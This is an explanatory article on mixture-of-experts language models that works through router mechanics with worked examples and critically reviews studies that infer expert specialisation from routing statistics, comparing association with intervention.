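# What router statistics can and cannot show about the experts in mixture-of-experts models

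## How does a mixture-of-experts layer work, and what does its router record?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. A small learned component, the router, picks which ones. This lets a model have a great many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but compute with only a small part of them at each step. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token (a word or a fragment of one).

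The mixture-of-experts idea is older than language models. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces it to early adaptive systems in which a gating function sent each input to the expert for its region of the input space. The name "expert" suggests that each sub-network specialises in something. Router choices are easy to log, so researchers have often used them to infer each expert's specialty, for example by concluding that an expert that receives mostly programming text is the code expert. Whether this inference holds depends on how much of a layer's behaviour the router's choices determine.

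### One token's path through a layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector, its hidden state, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token on its own. Each step computes an update and adds it to a running total, the residual stream, rather than overwriting the hidden state (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*). After the last layer, the model compares this total with a vector for every token in its vocabulary to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them.

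Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and a token arrives with the hidden state x = (−0.6, 0.8). Real hidden states are far longer, with 7,168 numbers in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. The router is a matrix with one row per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of its row and the hidden state. If A's row is (−2, 1), its score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Suppose the other rows give scores of 0 for B, −1 for C and 1 for D.

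A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by the rule exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Here A gets 0.644, B 0.087, C 0.032 and D 0.237. Top-k selection with k = 2 keeps A and D, and the other two experts do no work on this token. The layer then computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i produces from the hidden state and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top k. The sum y goes into the residual stream, and the token moves on to the next layer as x + y.

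Models compute routing weights in different ways, so a weight of 0.2 has no fixed meaning from one model to another. In the version that Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) give in *From Observation to Intervention*, the layer applies the softmax to all the experts' scores before selection, so A and D keep their weights of 0.644 and 0.237 and the layer discards the remaining 0.119. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, the layer selects first and applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, which yields 0.731 and 0.269 for the same scores. Both orders select the same experts, because a softmax preserves ranking. But a token's weights always add up to 1 when selection comes first, whereas their sum shrinks as the scores get closer when the softmax comes first. If all 64 experts in a layer have almost the same score and the layer picks eight, for example, the softmax-first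 weights of those eight add up to only about 0.125. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the softmax with the square root of a softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, and applies it to each expert's score separately.

Each expert computes its output separately from the router. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this computation neuron by neuron. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, its activation, which scales the neuron's fixed vector. The expert's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. A neuron's contribution to the layer is therefore the product of its expert's routing weight, its own activation and its fixed vector, and the router supplies only the routing weight. If the activations are near zero, or the scaled vectors cancel, an expert in the top k adds almost nothing, however large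 its routing weight.

### Shared experts, and how many experts current models have

Many models also contain shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's design uses them for knowledge that all tokens need, so that the other experts hold fewer duplicate copies of it. The same paper gives Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B as an example of a model without them. A shared expert's utilisation rate is 100% by construction, and no count of the router's choices shows how much of the layer's output came from it.

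The largest open-weight models now have hundreds of experts in every layer. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 896, of which the router selects 16 per token. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026, starts from K3 and has the same total of 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Experts the router chooses among, per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts |
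|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |

OLMoE, at the bottom of the table, is a small, fully open model used in many studies of what experts do. Much of the evidence comes from models of roughly its size. Herbst and colleagues examined twelve models, but not the largest ones, because they lacked the memory and computing power. They expect their findings to carry over because the large models route about as sparsely as some that they did examine. This is a reasonable guess, but it is untested.

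In both models described in *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function assigns experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers according to the token's identity alone. The word "bank" goes to the same experts in those layers whether the text is about rivers or loans, so routing counts there can reflect only vocabulary. DeepSeek-AI also uses the word "expert" for complete models that it trained separately on mathematics, coding and other fields, and then distilled into a single model by training that model to match their outputs. No step in this procedure assigns any of the 384 sub-networks in a layer to mathematics.

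### The usual statistics and what they omit

Because the router doesn't store its choices, researchers log them by running text through the model and saving, for each token and each layer, which k experts the router selected and with what weights. Router statistics are summaries of this log. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers and selects 16 experts in each, so a single token adds 1,472 entries to the log.

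The most common router statistic is the utilisation rate, the share of tokens for which the router selects a given expert. The router selects exactly k of a layer's N experts for each token, so the rates in a layer always average k/N, which is 12.5% in OLMoE and 1.8% in Kimi K3. A rate of 5% is therefore well below average in OLMoE but well above average in Kimi K3. Training also usually includes load balancing, which pushes the router to use experts evenly, so the rates partly reflect an engineering target. The rate also counts every selection equally, whether the expert's weight is 0.6 or 0.02.

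The mean routing weight fixes that last defect. Engmann and colleagues compute it by averaging an expert's weight over only the tokens the router sends to that expert. The mean therefore doesn't depend on how often the router selects the expert, so an expert that processes one token in a million can rank first.

For claims about subjects, the relevant figure is the share of tokens by subject, which has two easily confused forms. The first is the fraction of an expert's tokens that came from, say, medical text. The second is the fraction of all selections made on medical text that went to that expert. Zhou and colleagues use the second form and subtract the expert's average share across the other kinds of text, so that an expert used heavily on all text does not score highly on medicine for that reason alone. The first form also needs a correction, because if 40% of the corpus is code, an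 expert with 40% code tokens has no preference for code. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure routing specialisation, which is how far an expert's mix of tokens departs from the mix that its whole layer receives.

Neither correction fixes a more basic problem with the labels. When researchers label text by its source, they count every comma in a medical article as a medical token.

Co-activation is the share of tokens for which the router selects both experts in a given pair. If OLMoE's router picked eight experts at random for each token, it would select any particular pair on about 1.4% of tokens. A pair selected far more often than that might have some joint function, or its experts might both have high utilisation rates, in which case the router will often select them together anyway. Co-activation also does not show whether the two experts' outputs reinforce or cancel each other.

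All of these numbers summarise the routing weights g and do not include the expert's output E. Herbst and colleagues observe that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and the expert may still return a vector near zero. To find the text on which an expert was really active, they ranked passages by gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the routing weight multiplied by the length of the output vector.

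Engmann and colleagues obtained the same quantity by setting one expert's output to zero and measuring how far the layer's output moved. The other terms of the sum don't change, so this distance is exactly gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. In OLMoE its mean was 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, a 41-fold increase. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, which may explain part of the increase. The increase cannot show up in the average utilisation rate, because that average is 12.5% in both layers.

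The routing weight gives some information about the size of an expert's contribution, because it multiplies the expert's output. In Qwen1.5-MoE, another of the three models that Engmann and colleagues tested, experts with larger routing weights also tended to change the layer's output more. The rank correlations across its 60 experts ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 at the five layers they examined, which is loose enough that many experts will rank differently on the two measures.

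The direction of an expert's output is harder to recover. A long output vector may push the model towards the right next token, towards a wrong one, or in a direction that doesn't affect the choice of token. Comparing the expert's output with the vocabulary vectors of the candidate tokens gives an estimate of this push. This is a form of attribution, which estimates how much a component contributed to the result without changing the computation. The comparison works best near the end of the network. Herbst and colleagues warn that it is noisy in early layers, because many later layers have still to process the result.

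### An expert that is always there and an expert that decides

To illustrate the gap, suppose the four-expert layer is the last layer of a model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The model outputs "Canberra" if the first coordinate of the hidden state is positive and "Sydney" if it is negative. The second coordinate has no effect on the answer. As before, the token enters the layer with x = (−0.6, 0.8), so without this layer the model would output "Sydney".

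The router selects A with a weight of 0.644 and D with a weight of 0.237. Let A output (−0.05, 0) and D output (4, 0). The first coordinate then becomes

−0.60 + 0.644 × (−0.05) + 0.237 × 4 ≈ −0.60 − 0.03 + 0.95 = 0.32,

and the model outputs "Canberra". Without A's contribution the coordinate would be 0.35 and the answer would stand. Without D's it would be −0.63, and the answer would be "Sydney".

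Suppose the log covers ten tokens, including this one, and the router selects A nine times, B six times, C four times and D only for this token. Suppose also that A's mean routing weight is about 0.6. A then has the highest utilisation rate in the layer and D the lowest, so by that measure A is the most important expert and D the least. A is also well ahead of D by mean routing weight. The subject count would label D a geography expert because its only token comes from a question about geography, but D would get the same label even if its output were zero.

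Measuring the size of each expert's output would show that A contributes almost nothing, but not what D does. If D's output were (−4, 0), the coordinate would fall to −1.58, and D would be moving it strongly toward the wrong city. If D's output were (0, 4), the coordinate would stay at −0.63, the same as without D. The length of D's output and every entry in the router's log are the same in each version.

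These numbers are contrived, so although they prove that the log does not determine an expert's effect, they do not show how often a real expert's effect differs from what its count would suggest.

### Association and intervention

Reading the log and removing D from the sum belong on different rungs of the ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to arrange causal questions. The lowest rung is association, which concerns what occurs together, such as a falling barometer and rain. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one observes X. The next rung is intervention, which concerns what would happen to Y if someone set X by hand, and Pearl writes it P(Y | do(X)). For example, forcing the barometer's needle down would be an intervention, and it would not bring rain.

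A log can establish that the router sends code to one expert more often than it sends other text, which is a claim of association. The claim that the model would write worse code without that expert is about an intervention. It concerns functional specialisation, which is how far an expert's effect on the output is confined to particular tokens or tasks. An ablation, which removes the expert's contribution in one of several ways, tests this claim directly.

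Engmann and colleagues argue that work on shrinking mixture-of-experts models regularly infers the effect of removing experts from observed statistics, without testing it, when it ranks experts by averages over a corpus and deletes those at the bottom. They cite two precedents from other research on neural networks. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported in 2019 that attention weights, which many researchers had read as explanations of a model's predictions, do not predict the effect of perturbing the corresponding inputs. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of an input on which a model supposedly relied, stay much the same when the model's weights are randomised.

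Despite both precedents, a utilisation rate could still be a good guide to what an ablation would do, just as a barometer is a good guide to rain without causing it. Finding out requires comparing the two, which takes a lot of compute. One pass through a text yields router statistics for every expert, but ablating experts one at a time takes a separate run for each. Kimi K3 has 82,432 experts, not counting the shared ones. Even for a single token, where one can skip the experts that the router didn't select, 1,472 remain to be ablated.

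## What do experts seem to specialise in when their tokens are counted?

Counting the tokens that reach each expert is easy, so developers of open models have often published such counts. The results conflict, with different studies finding that experts specialise in grammar, individual words, topics or very little. Some of the conflict comes from real differences between models, and much of the rest comes from researchers' choices about what to count and what to compare the counts with.

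### Topic, grammar or vocabulary

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mixtral's experts specialise by subject. Each layer of the model has eight experts, and the router selects two of them for each token. The researchers ran the model on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source, and counted how often the router selected each expert in the first, middle and last layers. Each expert's share of the selections was very similar across arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a synthetic mathematics dataset had slightly different shares.

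Jiang and colleagues concluded that routing follows syntax more than subject. In their sample passages, the word "self" in Python code often had the same first-choice expert, and the indentation in code always did. But this part of the evidence comes from only a handful of passages, and it can't separate grammar from vocabulary, because "self" is a particular string of letters as well as a grammatical role.

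*OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of open models with 32 experts per layer, found that experts specialised most clearly in individual tokens. They showed almost no specialisation by source, such as books or code, or by programming language. Specialisation by human language was clearer, with Japanese and Korean text tending to go to the same expert. At the level of single tokens, the fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The words "can", "will" and "would" tended to go to one expert, and "have", "has" and "had" to another.

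These favourite tokens also explained why Expert 21 seemed to prefer code and mathematics. It received more of both than other experts did, and its favourite tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found strong subject preferences in *OLMoE*. For each source of text, they compared the share of tokens that the router sent to each expert with the 12.5% expected if all experts were used equally. Many experts' shares were far from 12.5%, and one expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens. The shares were much more even for general web text.

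*OLMoE* then repeated the count on Mixtral and, like Mixtral's developers, found little specialisation, so the models themselves differ in how much their experts specialise. Both *OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* suggest that this is because Mixtral's developers probably built its experts from an existing model with a single feed-forward network per layer, so the experts started out alike.

The subject specialisation of OLMoE's experts may still be partly specialisation in particular words. Muennighoff and colleagues also computed how often each expert was the router's first choice for each token in the vocabulary. In layer 7, one expert was the first choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of those of "Holy". Another was the first choice for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and 78% of those of "daughter". This second expert was also among the three most active on books, where family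 words are common. The words it was chosen for are related in meaning, which goes beyond routing each token separately, but this doesn't show that the expert would treat a neutral word such as "the" differently in a novel and in a physics paper.

### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested the grammar claim on a larger scale in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six models and labelled each token by part of speech, counting punctuation as a category. For each part of speech, they found the k experts in a layer that handled it most, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token, and computed those experts' share of the work on it. If all N experts in the layer were used equally, this share would be k/N. They then averaged the share over layers and parts of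 speech.

| Model | Average share | Share under even use | Difference (points) | Ratio | Mean divergence from corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 51.9% | 25.0% | 26.9 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral | 50.2% | 25.0% | 25.2 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| OLMoE | 48.8% | 12.5% | 36.3 | 3.9 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48.5% | 12.5% | 36.0 | 3.9 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 43.6% | 9.4% | 34.2 | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 38.9% | 6.7% | 32.2 | 5.8 | 0.73 |

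All six models in the table are well above even use, but which one specialises most depends on how the shares are compared. DBRX has the highest share. Subtracting the even-use figure from each share, as Antoine and colleagues do, puts OLMoE first. Dividing each share by that figure puts Qwen1.5-MoE first, although its share is the lowest of the six.

The even-use baseline is also flawed because experts that are heavily used on all text push the share up even if the router ignores grammar. The last column avoids this by comparing the mix of parts of speech that each expert receives with the mix in the whole corpus. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. It also ranks Qwen1.5-MoE first, with DBRX and Mixtral well below the rest.

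Antoine and colleagues also trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech using only the list of experts that processed it. It was right for 75% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model. This shows that routing carries grammatical information, but not that routers respond to grammar itself. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech, without any routing data, was right 91% of the time. A classifier could therefore identify the part of speech of most tokens even if the router responded only to the word itself.

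### What a share is compared with

The choice of baseline matters even more for subjects, because no corpus covers them all equally. Suppose a corpus has one million tokens, 400,000 of them code, and the router in a layer like OLMoE's selects expert P for 125,000 tokens, 50,000 of them code. Code makes up 40% of P's tokens, the same share as in the corpus, so the router selects P no more often for code than for other text.

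Now suppose the router selects expert Q for only 20,000 tokens, 12,000 of them code. Code makes up 60% of Q's tokens, one and a half times its share of the corpus. But Q receives just 3% of all code tokens, against P's 12.5%. On a chart that marks even use at 12.5%, P is on the line and Q is far below it, so the router appears to select Q less often for code than for other text, although code is overrepresented among Q's tokens and not among P's.

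Dividing an expert's code share by the corpus's code share fixes this, but the result still depends on how much of the corpus is code. Q receives 3% of code tokens and 1.33% of other tokens. If the router keeps those rates, Q's ratio rises from 1.5 to 2 when the corpus is 10% code and falls to about 1.1 when it is 80% code. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.25 whatever the mix, provided that the kinds of code and other text stay the same.

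In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) applied the corpus-share correction to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts strongly preferred code from GitHub or arXiv papers. But most ratios were close to 1, whereas a layer of dedicated subject experts would have produced many ratios near zero and a few very high ones. Lasy et al. take this as evidence against experts that each cover one broad subject, and propose instead that each expert serves a mixture of narrow, unrelated features.

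Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report that such experts exist in ten models, including gpt-oss-20b. Their score for an expert multiplies its selection rate on a subject by a measure of how far it favours that subject's important tokens over its unimportant ones. The score doesn't compare subjects, so an expert that the router uses in the same way on mathematics, law and history could still be the top mathematics expert. Do and colleagues also tripled the routing weight of the top-scoring expert on a sample of mathematics questions, and all ten models improved. This intervention is better evidence than the score, but it shows only that the boost helped with mathematics, not that the expert specialises in it.

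### First choices, layers and small samples

Researchers also have to decide whether to count all k selected experts or only the one with the highest weight. Jiang and colleagues did both when they measured how often Mixtral reuses an expert for consecutive tokens. On GitHub code, in the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 28.1% of the time. Random routing would give 1/8, or 12.5%. When they counted either of the two selected experts, the figure rose to 66.9%, but random routing would then give

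1 − (6/8 × 5/7) ≈ 46%.

The second percentage is much higher, yet it is only about 1.4 times what chance would give, against 2.2 times for the first.

The choice of whether to count all of the router's choices or only the first also limits how specialised an expert can look. In OLMoE, an expert's average share of tokens is 12.5% when all eight choices count, so no expert can exceed eight times the average. When only first choices count, the average is 1.6%, and an expert can reach 64 times that. Counting only first choices therefore allows larger contrasts but ignores seven of the eight experts that processed each token.

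*OpenMoE* reports no significant differences between layers, so it shows counts from only the third layer with experts. In OLMoE, however, preferences for particular tokens are stronger in later layers, where they follow the token the model is about to predict more than the one it has just read. Counting by input token alone would miss part of these preferences.

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also disputes the claim that context doesn't matter. It finds that token identity dominates routing in the first layers, but that routing in the middle layers clearly depends on context. When different tokens followed the same opening code, they shared experts in layer 14 about 14 times as much as they would under random routing.

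In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain routing by the similarity of hidden states. They placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in code, and found that in gpt-oss-20b the two occurrences shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. They suspect that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had too little training. Herbst and colleagues describe a loose progression with depth in the models they examined, from word fragments through syntax to subject knowledge and formatting. If they are right, studies that sample different layers could find different specialisms and all be correct.

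Small samples add noise, and the token count understates the problem because many tokens are repeats. For one of its task comparisons, *OpenMoE* used a set of writing conversations with 5,786 tokens, only 1,535 of them distinct. If a router sends every line break to the same expert, a hundred line breaks are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Rare tokens are a worse problem, because a token that occurs once has a first-choice expert that handles 100% of its occurrences, whatever the router has learned. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore left out tokens with fewer than ten appearances when they listed the tokens routed most consistently to particular experts in OLMoE.

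### The "Standing Committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that in each layer a small group of experts, which they call the Standing Committee, dominates whatever the subject of the text. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts, eight selected) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts, six selected, plus two shared experts). Their text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose 57 subjects they merged into nine areas, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law.

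They find the committee in four steps.

1. For each question, they record the softmax weights of all the experts in a layer, normally at the last token only. They average these over the questions in an area to get each expert's contribution there.
2. They keep the areas whose questions have distinctive routing. Their test is a silhouette score, which is high when questions are routed more like others in their own area than like those in the nearest other area.
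3. They rank the experts within each area and keep those that are in the top k in more than 80% of areas. With nine areas, that means at least eight.
4. From these candidates they keep the ones that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

The areas shared most of their experts. The overlap between two areas' top-k sets, measured as the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either set, averaged 0.87 in all three models. For sets of eight, that means seven or eight experts are usually the same. The committees had one to five members, and each held at most 70.5% of a layer's routing weight.

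The overlap is the strongest part of this evidence. The small size of the committees is weaker evidence because the method imposes it. The nine areas have eight top places each, or 72 in total, and a candidate needs at least eight of them, so at most nine experts can qualify, whether the layer has 64 experts or 6,400. The fourth step then shortens the list. Since a larger pool of experts could not have produced a much larger committee, the stable committee size across models is little evidence that the pattern is general, though Wang, Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that it is.

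The shares of routing weight also need a baseline. If the same six experts handled every question in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and split the weight equally, any four of them would hold 66.7% of it. The table compares the shares with this baseline for the nine layers that the study presents as representative.

| Model | Layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share if the same k experts split it equally |
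|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 4 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

In most of these layers, the committee's share is only a few percentage points above an equal split. When the areas have top experts in common, the committee almost automatically gets a large share, so a large share adds little evidence that an inner group dominates the other selected experts.

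The same arithmetic affects the claim that larger pools of experts concentrate routing more. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts contribute equally and approaches 1 when a few contribute everything. The coefficient was 0.896 for OLMoE and 0.947 for Qwen3. But if the same eight experts split all the weight equally, it would already be 0.875 with 64 experts and 0.938 with 128.

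The paper's abstract goes further and says that the committee consistently captures the majority of routing weight. But in the paper's layer-by-layer figures, the committee holds more than half the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers across the three models, and none of those 15 are in OLMoE.

It is uncertain how far the overlap extends beyond these questions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that MMLU questions are short, under 100 tokens. Reading the router at the last token narrows the evidence further. If every prompt ends with the same word, such as "Answer:", a router that chooses experts by token identity will pick the same ones in all nine areas.

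Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web passages in ten languages, grouped into four sets, and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers reported, experts from the MMLU committee for the same layer filled only eight of the 28 committee places. Chance would produce about one, so some experts do recur, but the committees change too much with the text to be called a fixed core.

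Committee membership also depends on k, the number of experts selected for each token. Reducing k from eight to six in OLMoE left only 39% of the original members on the committee, and reducing it to four left 17%.

### What the committee is supposed to do

Wang, Xu and colleagues also claim that the committee handles reasoning and syntax, while experts outside it supply specialised knowledge. They base this on a grid of tokens and committee members, in which they marked a cell when a token repeatedly activated an expert in at least three subject areas. They marked words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the", but rarely technical terms. However, this rule favours common words, because a chemical symbol that appears only in chemistry questions cannot activate an expert in three areas. Even if the router always sent "Suppose" to one expert, that would not show that the expert reasons.

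In their one intervention, they suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaled the remaining routing weights and had the model answer MMLU questions. Without suppression, the model got 39% right and failed to answer 3%. Suppressing the committee in layer 10, which is a single expert, lowered the score to 9% and raised the share of unanswered questions to 36%. Suppressing the committee in the last layer lowered the score to 3%.

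These large effects support the claim that the model needs these experts to answer such questions, but not the claim about reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that could no longer reason but could still pick a letter would get about 25% right. With the last layer's committee suppressed, only about 5% of the answers given were right, which suggests that the model's output had broken down more generally. Suppressing other experts with similar routing weights might have done the same damage. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committee with random experts or with equally heavily used experts outside it.

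## What makes a router choose one expert over another?

A router computes each expert's score as a single dot product with the token's hidden state, in which earlier layers have already mixed the token's identity with its context. The hidden state is the router's only input, and labels such as "noun", "code" and "biomedicine" come from researchers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that this operation accounts for the specialisation that researchers find in routing counts, and that the counts are hard to interpret because hidden states are hard to interpret.

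### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The router is a linear map, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states. If P is the router's matrix and x and x′ are the hidden states, then Px − Px′ = P(x − x′).

In the earlier four-expert example, suppose the router's rows are (−2, 1) for A, (4, 3) for B, (3, 1) for C and (1, 2) for D. For the hidden state (−0.6, 0.8), these rows give the scores 2, 0, −1 and 1, as before. A second token with the nearby hidden state (−0.5, 0.8) gets the scores 1.8, 0.4, −0.7 and 1.1, so the router again selects A and D.

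Very different hidden states can also get the same scores. Suppose the hidden state has a third coordinate, which every row of the router multiplies by zero. Then (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 5) are far apart but get identical scores. Many directions have no effect on a real router's scores. OLMoE's hidden states contain 2,048 numbers and its router produces only 64 scores, so at least 1,984 independent directions of change leave every score the same. An expert receives the whole hidden state, including the parts that didn't affect its selection, so it can compute quite different things for two tokens with identical scores.

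Proposition 1 of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick puts a limit on how far apart the scores of two tokens can be:

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(x − x′)‖.

Here Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of a sample of hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. The factor ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector that lies along those directions. The proof splits x − x′ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If hidden states hardly differ outside the main directions, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close along the main directions must have similar scores.

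The inequality is only an upper limit, so it implies nothing about tokens whose hidden states are far apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick nevertheless call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage in their abstract, but their own measurements contradict the claim that it is necessary. They compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web passages at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with different hidden states had scores ranging from similar to very different.

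The "sufficient" half also has a gap, because top-k selection turns scores into a yes-or-no choice. If the eighth and ninth experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. In another test, on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions of the hidden states, out of 2,048. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. The small remainder that the proposition ignores can therefore change which lower-ranked experts are chosen, and a utilisation rate counts those choices the same as the top one.

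The pattern is clearer for whole passages. Among 100 web passages and 100 mathematical ones, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs with one passage from each source had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source. A simple explanation for the subject preferences in models such as OLMoE is that mathematical text produces different hidden states from other text, so the router sends it to different experts. This would happen even if those experts did nothing specifically mathematical.

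### How a router's row comes to match its expert

Linearity explains why similar tokens go to the same experts, but not why they go to expert A rather than expert B. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) derive an answer from how training adjusts the weights. When the router selects an expert for a token, training adds multiples of the token's hidden state x to that expert's row in the router and to each row of the expert's input weights. In the kind of layer they analyse, and leaving load balancing aside, the token doesn't change the rows of unselected experts. A router row and its expert's input weights therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. A new token that resembles those tokens should get a high score from the router and a strong response inside the expert.

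They checked this prediction in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three models, higher router scores were associated with larger preactivations, the numbers that an expert's neurons compute from the hidden state before applying a nonlinear function.

In OLMoE, they also removed from each expert's input the component along its router row, while keeping the selected experts and their routing weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this increased the model's prediction error by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions. The experts evidently use the information that led the router to select them. This makes the routing score a better guide to an expert's activity, but not to the direction of its output, than it would be if routers and experts learned separately.

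In another experiment, Ahrac and colleagues trained a small model whose router had no learned weights. Each expert had a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each new token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, after a correction to balance the load. Perplexity on the training text (lower is better) was 15.40, against 15.01 with a comparable learned router. Much of what a router learns is therefore to send each token to experts that have already processed similar tokens, at least in a model of about a billion parameters.

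### Same question, different experts

Routing is still hard to interpret, because two texts that look alike to a reader may have quite different hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 questions from HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, and solutions written by 60 reasoning models. They measured which experts three mixture-of-experts models used for each solution. For every solution and layer, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections and compared these sets with the same overlap measure as the Standing Committee study.

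When different models solved the same math question, the routing of their solutions overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model solved different questions, and well above 60% when one model solved the same question twice. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as which question it answered, perhaps because the models' solutions differed in wording, length or layout.

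The 60% figure is harder to interpret than the comparison. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share three quarters of their members, but chance could produce that much overlap. If a layer used its experts almost evenly, each set would need to contain about 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.64/0.96, or 67%. Every text in the test was a solution to a mathematics problem, so the result provides little evidence about broader differences, such as those between mathematics and law. It does undermine finer claims, such as the claim that a certain expert handles a certain type of problem.

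### Prompts and answers

A language model first processes all the tokens of a prompt together and then generates its answer one token at a time. The Standing Committee study measured routing mainly at the last token of a question, before the model had generated any of the answer. Such counts apply to the answer only to the extent that routing during prompt processing predicts routing during generation.

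Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that the experts a model uses to read a prompt do not predict which experts it will use to answer. They gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain, the style of explanation or the language of the answer. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in each pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others, and the counts of expert use on the prompts did not indicate which would happen. This is a demanding test, though, because two prompts that differ only in the requested language share most of their tokens.

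Expert usage in a prompt better predicts expert usage in the answer when requests are more varied. Choi, Cho and colleagues (*ELDR*, 2026) compared the two for three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, on tasks such as code and medicine and on conversations in many languages. The correlation between a prompt and its own answer averaged 0.69. When they paired each prompt with the answer to a different request, the average was 0.18, so the agreement doesn't come mainly from experts that are popular on all text.

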